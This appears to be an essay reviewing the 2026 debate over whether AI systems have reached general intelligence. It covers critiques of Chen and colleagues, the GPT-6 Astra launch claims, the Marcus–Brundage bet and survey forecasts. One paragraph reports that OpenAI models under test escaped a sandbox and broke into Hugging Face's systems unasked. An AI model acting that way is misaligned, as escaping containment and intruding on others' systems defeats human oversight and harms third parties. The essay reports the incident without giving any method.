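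Another objection is that language models have no aims of their own. Chen and colleagues granted that even agents that write software usually act only after a user gives them a task. They answered that an Oracle of Delphi that gave correct answers only when asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner, writing at Daily Nous, thought they had dismissed the objection far too quickly. He argued that a general intelligence plausibly must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them, and that in using the oracle example they simply assumed it need not.

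Conner is right that the example proves little, but machines have also changed since he wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Fried (2026) recalls the incident in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. People had started the tests but had not asked for an attack on another company. Models can evidently adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Such goals fall short of the lasting purposes people have, which Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also consider necessary.

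Chen and colleagues answered the objection that models have no bodies by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Critics pointed out that Hawking had a body and a lifetime's experience of living in one. Daniel Story raised a more serious objection, that the article defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve movement. Chen and colleagues could resolve this by saying that they mean only intellectual tasks, as Turing and McCarthy did. Someone who thinks that catching a ball takes intelligence will want a different definition, but the two sides could still agree about what any machine can do.

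Some failures do suggest that text gives a model a poor grasp of physical things. A participant in the Leiter discussion described an experiment in which the statistician Gary Smith asked current models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew passable possums but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another participant blamed the way developers had joined separately trained vision and language systems, and expected the fault to disappear within one to three years. If it does, that would suggest the errors came from how systems were engineered in 2026 rather than from the limits of language models.

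### Errors and slow learning

One objection is that language models *hallucinate*, meaning that they state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues replied that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently, yet are still considered intelligent. A commenter at Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor who is asked about an unfamiliar subject can usually say where their knowledge is thin, and one could check whether they make more mistakes there. He doubted that a model would likewise make more errors where it warned that its knowledge was thin. The experiment with news sources suggests his doubt was reasonable for the models it tested.

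Models also need vastly more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays no worse than one who took one year. But Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and an early member of the AGI movement, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

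The two sides agree on how much training text the models need, but they judge intelligence differently. Chen and colleagues judge it by what a system can do once it has finished learning. Bach, like Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, judges it largely by how little the system needs in order to learn. The choice of standard has practical consequences. An employer can hire someone who took ten years to become good at chess, but would struggle with an assistant who needed thousands of examples to learn how the office files its invoices.

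Quattrociocchi and his co-authors add that supporters of the claim have lowered the standard. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people only recently redefined it by benchmark scores or economically useful work. Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition fits this account, but the economic version is older than they suggest, since Gubrud's 1997 definition already included replacing people in industrial work.

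### September 2026

The argument moved from journals to company briefings when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that if people later asked when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model." Fried reports that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the full post, which Kanchwala quotes in *'AGI Has Arrived'* (2026), Huang begins by saying that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and ends by promising 400,000 more. His company sells those processors, so his post is poor evidence that AGI has arrived.

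Brockman hedged his claim, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He pointed out that such a declaration no longer had contractual effects, as it had under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. He also complained that AGI was supposedly here but his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport, a task similar to the trip to the airport that McCarthy's 1958 program had planned.

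OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently used nearly the same words as Siegler. On a podcast he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Yet on 30 August the Japanese news site Ledge.ai had reported that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would not agree on the month or even the year.

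OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra does not meet this definition, judging by the tests that OpenAI and Epoch AI based on their own staff's work. Much economically valuable work is also physical. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objected that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the machine. The definition also leaves out much intelligent activity, such as unpaid care.

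The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, reviewed the claims on 10 September. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. It also found that many of the tests researchers have proposed had never been tried on Astra.

The review also raised the question of which system a claim describes. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An unreleased and more capable model had found it, and Astra had only converted it into a form that a computer could check. Combining the abilities of several systems gives a misleading picture of any one of them, as Nilsson had warned when he asked for a single machine that people could teach to do any job. A contributor to Leiter Reports went further, asking what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent,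 since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. For most purposes, it is enough to name the model and the harness and state what they can do together.

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone very likely will find them, but it is less clear what such failures would prove. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that machines will mix superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. A system could therefore make an obvious blunder and still have great general ability, or score high on an IQ test without having general ability. People have blind spots too: they can't sense electric fields in water,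 as some dolphins can, or compute a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI, had been using Astra when he spoke to Musser. He found that it did only what he could have done himself, though faster, and he thought it lacked a creative spark. This is an odd argument against human-level AI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would qualify by most definitions. His complaint is really about originality. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas, though it came from a different system. It does not show that a model would have chosen a fruitful problem or a promising approach without Alpöge.

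### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues with two co-authors, has also said what would change his mind. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus cited the list again in his answer to Huang.

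The bet still has a year to run. The right-hand column below compares each task with what was public in December 2026, but the bet's judges may be stricter or more lenient.

| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Close, since models now do this for major results; the bet asks for any proof in the literature |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Close, since Astra mastered unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but those were small puzzles |
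| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with little or no human help | Close in mathematics, apart from the amount of help |
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Depends on reliability |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Depends on reliability |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | Depends on reliability |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Depends on reliability |
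| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert | Depends on reliability |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help | No agreed example |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar with little or no human help | No agreed example |

If the judges accept the top three tasks and reject the bottom two, the machines must succeed at all five in the middle. Current models can do each of those five some of the time, but the bet depends on whether they can do them reliably. A lawyer who files briefs every week, for example, needs a model that never invents a case.

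The list is a better test than most because Marcus and Brundage fixed it in advance and still disagree about the likely result. It is also harder to meet than the definition Chen and colleagues use. Very few people could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so a system could fail the test and still have the general intelligence of an educated adult.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

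*Turing cycles* (2026), a short comment on the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a mixed collection of abilities, so the answer to the article's question is partly yes and partly no. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why no formula can settle the matter. To give a system a single score, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts and choose how to combine the results, and equally reasonable choices could give quite different scores. Those choices also reflect people's values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, classified the definitions of AGI and found that they reflect incompatible values.

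Once someone fixes a definition, much of the argument becomes ordinary disagreement about machines.

| AGI means | Used by | Do the leading systems of December 2026 qualify? | What is left to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | Whether the name suits something so modest |
| The breadth and depth of an individual person's intellect | Chen and colleagues | Probably, if lasting memory is not required | How reliable the systems are at practical work |
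| Better than people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | No | How soon they might be |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do | Chollet, and roughly Bach | No, if training counts as experience | Whether it should count |
| Reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, with lasting goals | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Partly | How they cope outside tests |
| Good answers produced by a process like ours | Maudlin | No | Which similarities matter |

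Further experiments could change the verdict on economically valuable work and show whether models can predict when they are likely to be wrong, but they could not settle whether Maudlin or Chen is using the word correctly. Agüera y Arcas and Marcus could agree on every score Astra has received and still disagree about whether AGI is here.

### What researchers expected

Surveys of researchers have the same problem with wording. The research group AI Impacts has asked researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when they expect *high-level machine intelligence*, which it defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider whether machines could do the tasks, not whether anyone would use them. In 2022 the combined forecast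 of 738 researchers gave an even chance by about 2060. In the autumn of 2023 the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The even-chance date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two dates should be about the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better can presumably do every occupation better too. At least one of the dates is therefore a poor guide to when machines will reach that level. Both questions also include physical work, so neither date is a forecast for human-level AI in McCarthy's sense.

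The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked about the method of reaching AGI instead of the date. Its panel on the future of AI research reported in March 2025 that 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. McCarthy had said much the same in 2004 about faster computers and bigger neural nets. The result is hard to check because developers never scaled up one fixed approach, and by the time the panel reported they were already adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to models trained on text. Given the proofs of 2026, a respondent in the majority could say either that the prediction was wrong or that the approach had changed.

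Forecasts of particular numbers are easier to score. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, had underestimated the results most. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd it had passed that by July. Todd, who had expected more than most people, predicted that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent in September.

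This record is a good reason to distrust the late dates in the older surveys. It is a weaker guide to when machines will do most jobs, because people can only score forecasts of things they can count. Models have done worse at ordinary work than their benchmark scores suggested, so a forecaster could greatly underestimate scores on FrontierMath and still be about right on how many firms would hand a whole job to a machine.

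Much now depends on the factual question of whether AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI said Astra was its first release for which earlier models had played a significant part in supervising the training. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. It attributed an unusually strong result from one of its Gemini 4 models to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains.

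Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes 30 per cent more work than the one before, and AI makes researchers 30 per cent more productive, progress continues at the old pace, although it would have slowed without AI. A steady index therefore cannot show how much AI contributes. Google DeepMind could find out by taking AI tools away from some of its research teams for a few months, though this would slow those teams down.
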